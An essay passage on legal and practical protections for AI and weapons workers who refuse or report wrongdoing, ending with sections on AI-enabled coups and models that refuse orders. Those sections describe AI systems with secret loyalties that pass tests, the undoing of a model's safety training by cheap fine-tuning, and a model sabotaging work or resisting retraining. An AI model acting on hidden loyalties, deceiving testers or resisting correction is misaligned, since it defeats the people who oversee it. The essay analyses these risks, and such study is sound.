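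An earlier case at the NSA ended worse for those involved. In 2002 several former NSA staff and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about an expensive surveillance project, and Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the investigators. In 2007 the FBI searched their homes while looking for the source of a newspaper story on warrantless wiretapping. None of them was the source. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act over other material, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2011 after the serious charges collapsed. The government has never said it suspected them because of the complaint, but the complaint had identified them as critics.

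### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is more generous than American law on most points. It covers contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

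Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send questions back through it. For the first eight months, anyone who used the tool had to rely on anonymity for protection, unless another EU law covered the breach.

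Neither the Directive nor the AI Act gives much protection to someone working on a classified military project. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, so removing a safeguard from such a system would not breach the Act. The Directive leaves national laws on classified information in place and does not limit each country's responsibility for its own security. Member states may protect more than the Directive requires, but Germany's implementing law, for example, excludes most classified material.

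The AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army still has duties under the Act for the civilian product. An employee in Dublin who reported that the company had hidden a dangerous capability from the AI Office should keep her protection even if the army also uses the model. She would lose it if her complaint were about a version built only for the army. The engineer in California could also report to the AI Office, but European law would do little to stop her American employer from dismissing her.

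### New York and the federal AI bill

New York lawmakers removed employee protections from an early draft of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, before passing it in June 2025. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, AI staff in New York will rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects people who refuse to take part in activity they reasonably believe to be illegal or dangerous to the public. Illinois also has a general law that covers refusals. Neither state can overrule a federal decision about a security clearance.

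The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would protect reports of any AI-related violation of federal law or of failures to deal with a substantial danger to public safety or national security. The second category matters because much dangerous AI work is legal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill also covers independent contractors, whom AI companies use heavily for training and safety testing.

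AIWI (2026), a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, asked Congress in July to strengthen the bill. It wants courts to have the power to intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, as California law allows. It also wants protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and a ban on confidentiality terms that discourage reporting.

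The bill would help the engineer only if she disclosed secrets solely to people cleared to receive them, because it protects "any lawful act" of providing information, and passing secrets to an uncleared person is usually a crime. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a whistleblower section, so similar protections are likely to be proposed again in the next Congress.

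### Whom the engineer can tell

Under California's general law and the defence-contractor law, she may report internally, provided she picks someone with the right responsibilities. Her manager is the obvious first choice, and the fastest if the manager has misunderstood what the customer wants. But the manager gave her the instruction, and may repeat her concern to the customer. The company's anonymous hotline is worse, because the people who run it may not have clearances.

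An inspector general can receive classified information, see the government's legal opinion and question the officials involved. If the customer is an ordinary part of the Pentagon, an employee who reports this way has the right to a jury trial if the company punishes her. If the customer is the NSA, she can still report to an inspector general but cannot sue over retaliation. In either case she cannot make the inspector general act quickly, and the company could remove the safeguard before the investigation ends.

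A congressional committee is probably her best chance of changing anything if the administration itself wants the surveillance, because it is outside the executive branch and can hold hearings and threaten the programme's budget. If the customer is the Army, the law protects her for telling any member of Congress, though she still has to follow the rules for handling secrets. If the customer is an intelligence agency, she should go only to an intelligence committee or one of its members.

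California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office can't normally receive classified American information. She might manage to describe the problem without classified details, but the customer and the purpose are probably classified themselves. A journalist could publicise the programme fastest, but if she went to one, none of the American laws above would protect her. Courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence to Espionage Act charges, and Israel's judges did not accept it from Mordechai Vanunu.

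If a safety engineer at the same company discovered that it had hidden a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and no government was involved, she could go to the attorney general under SB 53, ask a judge for immediate relief and describe everything she knew. An AI employee therefore has the least protection when the pressure comes from the state. Part of this is hard to avoid, since a government has to limit who hears its secrets. But letting officials order a reprisal and denying intelligence contractors access to the courts are choices, and the Senate's bill shows that they can be changed.

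### What companies have promised

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit terms, which put departing employees' vested shares at risk, barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had promised not to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, had refused to sign although he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms.

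In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let staff go public if those channels failed. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents SB 53 as a response to concerns like these, though the law doesn't protect staff who go public.

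The companies have met some of these demands. Later in 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to go to government agencies. In October 2024 Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

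Published policies help because staff can hold an employer to them and journalists can ask why it broke them. But the employer sets these rules and can withdraw a public commitment when its interests change, as Google did in 2025. A company also cannot restore a security clearance or stop a prosecution. It can at least avoid making matters worse, for instance by forbidding managers to ask who has spoken to Congress.

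In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Outside evaluators don't own shares in the company or answer to its managers, so embedding them could make companies less dependent on employees willing to risk their careers to report problems.

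Outside evaluators would be less useful on classified work. The customer would have to clear them, and could refuse. An employee who confided in one would also take a legal risk, because neither SB 53 nor the defence-contractor law lists outside evaluators among the people she may tell. California could fix this in SB 53 by adding them to the list.

### Other ways to protect staff

**A cleared channel to legislators** would address the engineer's main problem, which is that nearly everyone she can safely tell works for the executive branch. Congress could set up a small office with cleared staff from both parties to take reports from any AI contractor, without telling the agency who made them. She would not need to know which committee has authority over her customer. But legislators who learn a secret may be unable to act on it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned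 to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he was not allowed to explain. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents to journalists.

**Legal-defence funds** help with the cost of a case that could last for years. Several of these laws let successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees, but only after the case ends. A lawyer also needs a clearance to discuss classified facts. In 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented the officer behind the Ukraine complaint, and Zaid sued to reverse the decision. A fund would do more good if it paid several cleared lawyers in advance, so that clients would still have help if one lost clearance.

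**Longer visa grace periods** would help foreign staff. A defence contractor's employee may have to wait 210 days before she can sue, but a worker on an H-1B visa can usually stay only 60 days after losing her job. She could therefore have to leave the country five months before her case reached a court. Congress could let people with a pending retaliation complaint stay until it is decided. It would need to do this by statute, because an administration that wanted to punish someone could change a regulation or refuse to use its discretion. Few foreigners hold American clearances, so this would mostly protect people on unclassified work.

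**Relocation help** does little for an American who can already change jobs, but it might have saved Omid Kokabee if he had been able to bring his family out and stop travelling to Iran. British academics set a precedent in 1933, when they founded a council to find posts for scholars dismissed by the Nazis, with Ernest Rutherford as its president. Its successor still helps academics in danger. The help has to come before the government imposes an exit ban, and it has to include relatives, or the government can put pressure on those left behind. A programme aimed openly at Chinese AI researchers could backfire by giving officials another reason to take away their passports.

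**A contractual right to reassignment** would cover people who object to lawful work, whom whistleblower law mostly doesn't protect. It could let employees decline military projects without losing pay, rank or unvested shares, as long as the company had other work for them. German courts already require employers to consider something like this. The right would cost a large AI company little, since most of its work is civilian, and would probably help it keep staff it would otherwise lose. It would stop a project only if so many specialists used it that the company ran out of staff. The company might then try to cancel the right, so employees would be safer if it were in their individual contracts rather than in a company policy.

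The engineer in the example would benefit most from the cleared reporting channel and the end of ordered reprisals. The reassignment right and the federal bill would probably matter more to most other AI staff, who will never see a classified document.

### The risk of leaks

Governments object that every additional channel makes secrets more likely to leak. A report on a classified AI project may reveal a target, a source or a weakness in the model, and each new recipient is another person whom a foreign service could bribe or hack. Even an unclassified report could be dangerous if it explained how to remove a safeguard. A related argument in the order of November 2026 is that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they can't rely on it staying confidential. An engineer who sees only part of a programme may also mistake legal work for wrongdoing and expose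 it.

This objection is strong against letting people take classified information to the press, but much weaker against cleared channels. The defence-contractor law has listed Congress as a recipient of reports for decades, and members of the intelligence committees already receive far more sensitive secrets than one engineer could bring them. SB 53 also keeps staff reports out of public records because releasing them might threaten public safety.

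Defenders of wider reporting channels argue that such channels reduce leaks, since people who are ignored or punished for raising concerns internally may take them outside. Snowden is their usual example. He was working for a contractor when he copied the NSA's files, and said he had no protected way to object. The law protecting contractors who reported wrongdoing did exclude intelligence work at the time. But he also took a huge number of documents that had nothing to do with surveillance of Americans, and it is unclear whether a better channel would have satisfied him. Officials say he could have taken his concerns to other people and did not seriously try to.

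Drake's case suggests that the treatment of people who use the existing channels matters more than the number of channels. An engineer who knows that the FBI searched the homes of people who had complained through official channels has less reason to trust those channels, and perhaps less reason to avoid a journalist.

The case for protecting public disclosure is stronger outside classified work, because company secrets don't deserve the same protection as military ones. AIWI's proposal and the EU Directive both treat public disclosure mainly as a last resort. A company could still lose valuable information to a competitor if an employee exaggerated a danger. A court could deal with that by asking whether her belief was reasonable and whether she had revealed more than she needed to.

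## What made refusal possible: the cases compared with research on disobedience

The table sets eleven people or groups who refused, left, disclosed or sabotaged weapons-related work beside two who agreed to do it.

| Case | Worst threat | Family within reach | Easy to replace | Known abroad beforehand | Allies | Way out | Cost | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahristani, 1980 | Death | Yes | Yes | Little | None with power | None until 1991 | Held until 1991, about eleven years in all | None visible |
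| Jafar, 1980 (agreed) | Prison | No | No | Little | None with power | None | 20 months' detention | Led it |
| Tupolev, 1939 (agreed) | Camp or death | Yes | No | Yes | His team | None | Nearly four years' custody | A new bomber |
| Buchenwald prisoners, 1943–45 | Death | Varied | Partly | Hardly | Each other | None | None for the sabotage | Useless vaccine |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Arrest if he talked | No | Yes | No | Chadwick | Return to Britain | Lost papers | None visible |
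| Kapitsa, 1945 | Arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stalin, up to a point | Off the committee only | His institute, for eight years | None visible |
| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | None | No | No | Yes | Each other, the press | Not needed | None | No bomb programme existed |
| Vanunu, 1986 | Prison | Yes | Had already left | No | A newspaper | Abroad, until his abduction | 18 years in prison | None |
| Pasechnik, 1989 | Severe, if caught | Unclear | Yes | No | British intelligence | Defection | Exile | Foreign inspections |
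| Mirzayanov, 1992 | Prison | Yes | Yes | No | Journalists, US scientists | Emigrated later | His job, weeks in custody | None visible |
| Kokabee, 2011 | Prison | Yes | Probably | No | Scientific societies, after his arrest | None after his arrest | Five years in prison | None known |
| Google staff, 2018 | Dismissal | No | Not quickly | No | Over 3,000 colleagues | Easy | A dozen jobs | A change of contractor |
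| Anthropic, 2026 | Loss of business | No | Yes | Yes | Rivals' staff, one court | Could decline to sell | Pentagon contracts | A change of supplier |

Of the factors in the table, whether people could leave best predicts how much they suffered for refusing. Rotblat and Google's engineers, who could go elsewhere, lost little, while Shahristani and Kokabee, who could not, spent years in prison. Vanunu and Kapitsa are exceptions. Vanunu had already reached London when Israeli agents lured him away and took him back to Israel. Kapitsa couldn't leave the Soviet Union, but he spent his disgrace in his own country house.

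Being hard to replace seems to help mainly people who can leave. Google could not quickly replace its engineers, so it gave up a contract partly to keep them. The Soviet state could not easily replace Tupolev or Sakharov either, so it kept Tupolev in prison and sent Sakharov to a closed town. A prisoner's scarce skills give his captors a reason to hold him, though they may also keep him alive.

The severity of the threat does little to explain who refused, since Shahristani faced worse than Jafar but only Shahristani refused. Fame explains only slightly more. It probably protected Kapitsa, but it did not save Nikolai Vavilov, and Kokabee became well known only after he was imprisoned.

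Most of the programmes went ahead much as before. The clearest exceptions are the Buchenwald vaccine and Pasechnik's defection, and neither was an open refusal. The prisoners kept working and exploited a supervisor who could not check the result. Pasechnik took what he knew to governments that could demand inspections.

Thirteen cases can't support much more than this. The sample favours survivors and famous people, so it probably understates how much refusers suffered in police states. It also leaves out engineers who quietly took another job, so it probably overstates how much refusers suffered in democracies. It may understate the effects of refusal too, because the most successful sabotage would have gone unnoticed.

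### Milgram's experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher also records the people who obey. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers at Yale University give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. Milgram (1963) recruited men, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, through a newspaper advertisement and by post. Each man acted as a "teacher" and was told to punish a "learner" for every mistake by pressing the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but, in most versions, shouted in pain and demanded to be let out. An experimenter told hesitant teachers to go on, but he did not threaten them, and they kept their $4.50 fee whatever they did.

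The standard result of Milgram's obedience experiments, that most people obey to the end, comes from one of 23 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went to the maximum 450 volts. The rate depended heavily on how the experiment was set up.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard: the learner shouts from the next room | 25 of 40 |
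| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Another teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting directions | 4 of 20 |

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes a version of the experiment in which two actors posed as fellow teachers and then rebelled. The first left the shock machine after 150 volts. The second left after 210, saying he was not willing to shock a man against his will. By then 25 of the 40 real participants had also stopped, compared with 8 at the same point in a comparison group without rebels. Nothing else Milgram tried in the series undermined the experimenter's authority as much. When the two actors obeyed instead, 29 of 40 participants continued to the end, only three more than in the comparison group.

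Most of the people who defied the experimenter denied that the rebels were the deciding factor. Twenty-seven said they would have stopped anyway. But only 14 of 40 people in the comparison group stopped, so about half of those 27 were probably wrong about themselves. This is a reason to read refusers' memoirs with caution, because refusers may also credit their own conscience for a decision partly due to a colleague.

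When the experimenter in Milgram's study was out of the room, some participants' behavior resembled minimal compliance. Milgram wrote in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that they secretly gave weaker shocks than ordered and assured the experimenter by telephone that they were following instructions. They found it easier to deceive him than to confront him, and Landau apparently found the same with Soviet officials in 1952.

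Most weapons engineers are in a position similar to that of participants in one of Milgram's experiments who did a subsidiary job, such as reading out the test questions, while somebody else pressed the shock switch. Of those 40 participants, 37 carried on. An engineer who improves a guidance sensor or cleans up training data can likewise feel that the decision to hurt anyone belongs to another person.

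### How well the results have held up

Later researchers have found similar obedience, though usually in milder versions of the experiment. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 participants in Poland pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts, when they only had to test the learner.

The effect of rebelling peers is less certain. In 2009 the American psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons and recorded who was ready to continue. In his basic version, 28 of 40 participants were ready to continue. When participants first saw another teacher refuse at 90 volts, 19 of 30 were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a critique of the study, Miller argued that Burger's procedure differed too much from Milgram's to explain the result. For instance, Burger used only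 one rebel, who quit before the learner had seriously protested. Perhaps a lone early objector seems squeamish, and refusing looks normal only after a second person does it.

Critics who have studied Milgram's archive doubt that his participants believed in the shocks. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, by Gina Perry and colleagues, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), Perry said this meant obedience was less automatic than Milgram had claimed. An article in Scientific American counters that participants overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed in the set-up. Both sides can cite Milgram's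 questionnaire, in which about 56 per cent said they had fully believed in the shocks and another 24 per cent said they had had doubts but thought the shocks were probably real.

If participants who doubted that the pain was real obeyed more often, the figure of 25 out of 40 overstates how many people will knowingly torture a stranger. This bias matters less when comparing versions of the experiment, unless the rebels also convinced participants that the pain was real.

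Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of recordings from 136 sessions. Every shock was supposed to follow a five-step memory test, but no obedient participant carried out all the steps throughout. Obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who later refused had broken the rules in 30.6 per cent of theirs. The experimenter rarely objected as long as the shocks continued. Kaposi and Sumeghy think participants felt trapped once the experiment no longer served its stated purpose, though the tapes can't show what anyone was thinking.

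We can't use these percentages to estimate how many physicists would build a bomb for a dictator. Milgram's participants gave up one hour and risked only an awkward conversation, while an expert under threat may have years to think and a family to protect. In one variation, Grzyb and Doliński (2017, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*) told participants that they would swap places with the learner afterwards, and obedience did not fall. Fear for themselves apparently had little effect on how these participants behaved, but it strongly influenced Jafar's decision. The findings about visible refusal by peers, distance from the harm and absent supervisors seem more likely to apply to experts, because they also fit several of the historical cases.

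### Germans who refused to kill civilians

German soldiers and policemen ordered to shoot civilians during the Second World War widely believed that they could be killed for refusing. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, searched the records of West German war crimes investigations and found 85 cases of people who had refused to kill civilians or Soviet prisoners of war. He could not prove that any of them had died for refusing. In 49 of the cases (57.6 per cent), the refuser suffered no negative consequences.

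| Consequence (a case can appear more than once) | Cases of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Reprimand, or a threat that nobody carried out | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or an investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| Minor tasks at the killing, such as guarding the site | 4 |
| Punitive posting to a combat unit | 3 |
| Concentration camp | 1 |

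An earlier German study by Herbert Jäger, which shares many of these cases, found similar results. Of its 103 refusals, 54 had no bad consequences. Witnesses claimed that refusers had suffered serious harm in 14 cases, but investigators disproved some of these claims or found another cause for the harm. Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* reports that Kitterman later extended his count to 135 cases, still without a death.

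Two-thirds of the refusers Kitterman studied were officers, who knew the rules and could appeal to someone higher up. In 1941 an officer of the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, asked the police commander Bernhard Griese for men to shoot Jews. Griese travelled to headquarters in Königsberg and returned with a written order that required him to supply men only if his own superior told him to in writing. An investigation into his conduct came to nothing, and he soon received a medal. Griese had a second authority he could obey, as did Milgram's participants when two experimenters disagreed.

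Griese's success did not save anyone, because the SD shot the 365 Jews itself while he was away. The killers had plenty of replacements, which also helps explain why the regime could be lenient.

Other officers avoided giving a direct answer. USHMM's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes a German battalion commander who ordered three company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas in October 1941. One obeyed immediately and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry it out and went to his office.

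Kitterman's evidence could miss refusers who were executed, because they could not testify. Still, thousands of defendants and their lawyers had a strong reason to look for such a case, since it would have supported the plea that they had killed under duress. Their failure to produce a proven one is strong evidence against such executions. Refusing to kill civilians was also much safer than refusing to serve. The regime beheaded Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer, in August 1943 because he would not fight for it.

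The study's most useful lesson for cases involving experts is that people can greatly overestimate the penalty for refusing one task. That does not justify concluding that an Iraqi physicist overestimated it. Kitterman's refusers mostly belonged to the regime's own forces and had superiors to appeal to, and the regime could easily find others to do the shooting. A scientist already in prison has none of these advantages, and a state that needs his skill has more reason to press him.

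Nikolaus Hornig was the only refuser in the table whom the SS sent to a concentration camp. In November 1941 he refused to have 780 Soviet prisoners shot, and he also told his men that such killings were a crime. An SS court charged him mainly with undermining their fighting spirit. He spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald, although he kept his rank and his officer's pay. The US Army also distinguished between refusing and telling others, though more mildly, when it let Rotblat leave Los Alamos but threatened to arrest him if he told anyone why.

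### How one refusal spreads

Both authorities had reason to worry, because a small change in one person can decide what a whole group does. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. Someone with a threshold of zero will go first, and someone with a threshold of three waits for three others.

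Take ten engineers who have all received the same order, with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The engineer with threshold 0 refuses. Nobody else will move after seeing just one refusal, so it stops there, and a manager would conclude that the other nine are content. Now suppose that one of the two engineers with threshold 2 has a slightly worse week and would join a single colleague. The thresholds become:

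0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first refusal now brings a second, the second brings a third, and so on until all ten have refused, even though the average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. If N(r) is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower, refusals keep growing as long as N(r) is larger than r and stop when the two are equal. In the first group N(1) is 1, so refusals stop at one. In the second N(1) is 2, N(2) is 3 and N(9) is 10, so they continue to ten.

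Milgram's figures roughly fit this picture. About 14 of 40 people stopped with no example to follow, and 36 of 40 stopped after two others had. Around 22 of the 40 may therefore have had a threshold of one or two.

Secrecy works by hiding how many people have refused. If officials tell the second group that the first engineer has left to look after a sick relative, the engineer with threshold 1 still sees no refusals, and all nine stay. Rotblat's cover story about his wife may have had this effect at Los Alamos, though nobody knows how many of his colleagues were close to leaving.

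Splitting up the work has a similar effect even if nobody lies. Suppose engineers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the second group work in one building and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in another, and each sees only the people nearby. In the first building one engineer refuses, but the next is waiting for two others to refuse. In the second nobody refuses, because everyone is waiting for at least one other person. Only one engineer now refuses instead of all ten, though nobody has been threatened or changed their opinion. Projects are usually compartmented to keep secrets from spies, but a manager who knew who the doubters were could also use the compartments to keep them apart.

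Open letters do the opposite, because they show how many people have signed. In November 2023, in a dispute unrelated to weapons, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was reinstated within five days. The staff had unusually low thresholds for joining, since Microsoft had offered them jobs and a planned sale of their shares depended on the company surviving. The staff letters about military work in 2026 were also public, but they threatened no mass departure and achieved less.

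A sealed pledge could help a group stuck at one refusal. Each engineer privately promises to refuse if enough others promise too, and nobody sees the names until that number is reached. All ten people in the first group would refuse if the other nine did, so a pledge that took effect at ten signatures would succeed where the lone refuser failed. In a police state, however, the police would want to get hold of the list.

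Employers can also raise thresholds by punishing the first people to act. After Google fired employees over protests in 2024, anyone deciding whether to join another protest there had to consider the risk of being fired. Granovetter's model treats thresholds as fixed, so it can't predict how many of the remaining staff such dismissals frighten and how many they anger.

### When models do the work

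A general refusal hurts an employer only if the employer needs the staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need. *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of the report, points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If enough of them stay at home, they can block an illegal seizure of power. If AI systems did these jobs better than people, a leader could do without anyone who objected.

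Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They see three dangers: an AI workforce could be built to obey only the head of an institution, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup using such systems, and that established democracies are also at risk.

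Part of this appears to be under way, according to the AI companies' own reports. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

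The companies reported these figures themselves and gain from looking advanced. Anthropic says that it counts only work under human supervision and that it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues in July, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

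A company that gets 80 per cent of its code from a model does not need 80 per cent fewer people, and it may depend more than before on the few who can judge that code. For now, staff have probably lost less leverage than the headline figures imply. A better measure of leverage would be how long a company could keep training and deploying its best models if half its researchers left, but no company has published such an estimate.

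But the trend is bad for refusers even before anyone is fully replaceable. A state that once had to win over a thousand engineers may soon need only fifty, whom it could pay very well or watch closely. In the threshold model, a smaller group is also less likely to include someone who will refuse first. And the specialists who remain would increasingly be those the company had chosen to keep.

### Models that refuse

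If AI models take over the experts' work, perhaps they should also refuse some orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. They call agents that are loyal to their user and indifferent to the law "AI henchmen", and think them especially dangerous when governments use them. Because an AI agent can't be imprisoned for obeying a plainly illegal order, as a soldier can, the restraint has to come from its design.

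Anthropic adopted something similar in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It says that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many hands to help them, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may object openly, but it must not lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining. At least for now, it should also avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Of the forms of resistance used by human experts, Anthropic therefore permits open refusal and rules out minimal compliance and most disclosure.

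One objection is that somebody has to decide what is unlawful. A model has only the information its user gives it, and an official planning something illegal could describe it as an exercise or attach a false legal opinion. Honest lawyers also disagree, as the two court rulings on Anthropic showed. An army would have no use for a model that refused everything doubtful, but if the model refused only flagrant crimes, it would allow a lot of harm, including harm the legislature had made legal.

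Governments make the related complaint that a company's training choices would limit an elected government. Law-following AI addresses this better than a constitution full of the company's own values, because legislatures and courts write the law. It does so only partly, since the company would still choose how the model interprets the law in hard cases. An American supplier might also lose the Pentagon's business under the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic if its model refused unlawful orders.

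Retraining is the harder problem. A physicist can still refuse after 22 days of torture, but whoever controls a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain it to comply. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Developers have since improved their defences against outsiders, but a developer or government with the weights can still train the model however it likes. Anthropic's constitution covers only general-access Claude models and allows for specialised models with different rules.

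Copies of a model also refuse differently from people. Engineers vary in what they will accept, so an order that most of them follow may still meet one objector who prompts others to refuse. Ten thousand copies with the same training will tend to give the same answer. Their joint refusal would be hard to overcome if the training held, but if someone had altered it, none of them would refuse.

Davidson and colleagues' warning about secret loyalties applies here too, because a model could pass every public test of lawfulness and still obey one person in a situation the testers never tried. Outside auditors could look for this if they had access to the version in use, not just the one on sale.

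To retrain a model so that it no longer refuses, a government still needs engineers who know how the model was built, and those engineers can refuse, resign or tell an inspector general. Refusal by engineers and refusal by models therefore support each other as long as people do the training. Once models can retrain other models unaided, an official could remove a model's refusals without involving anyone who might object.
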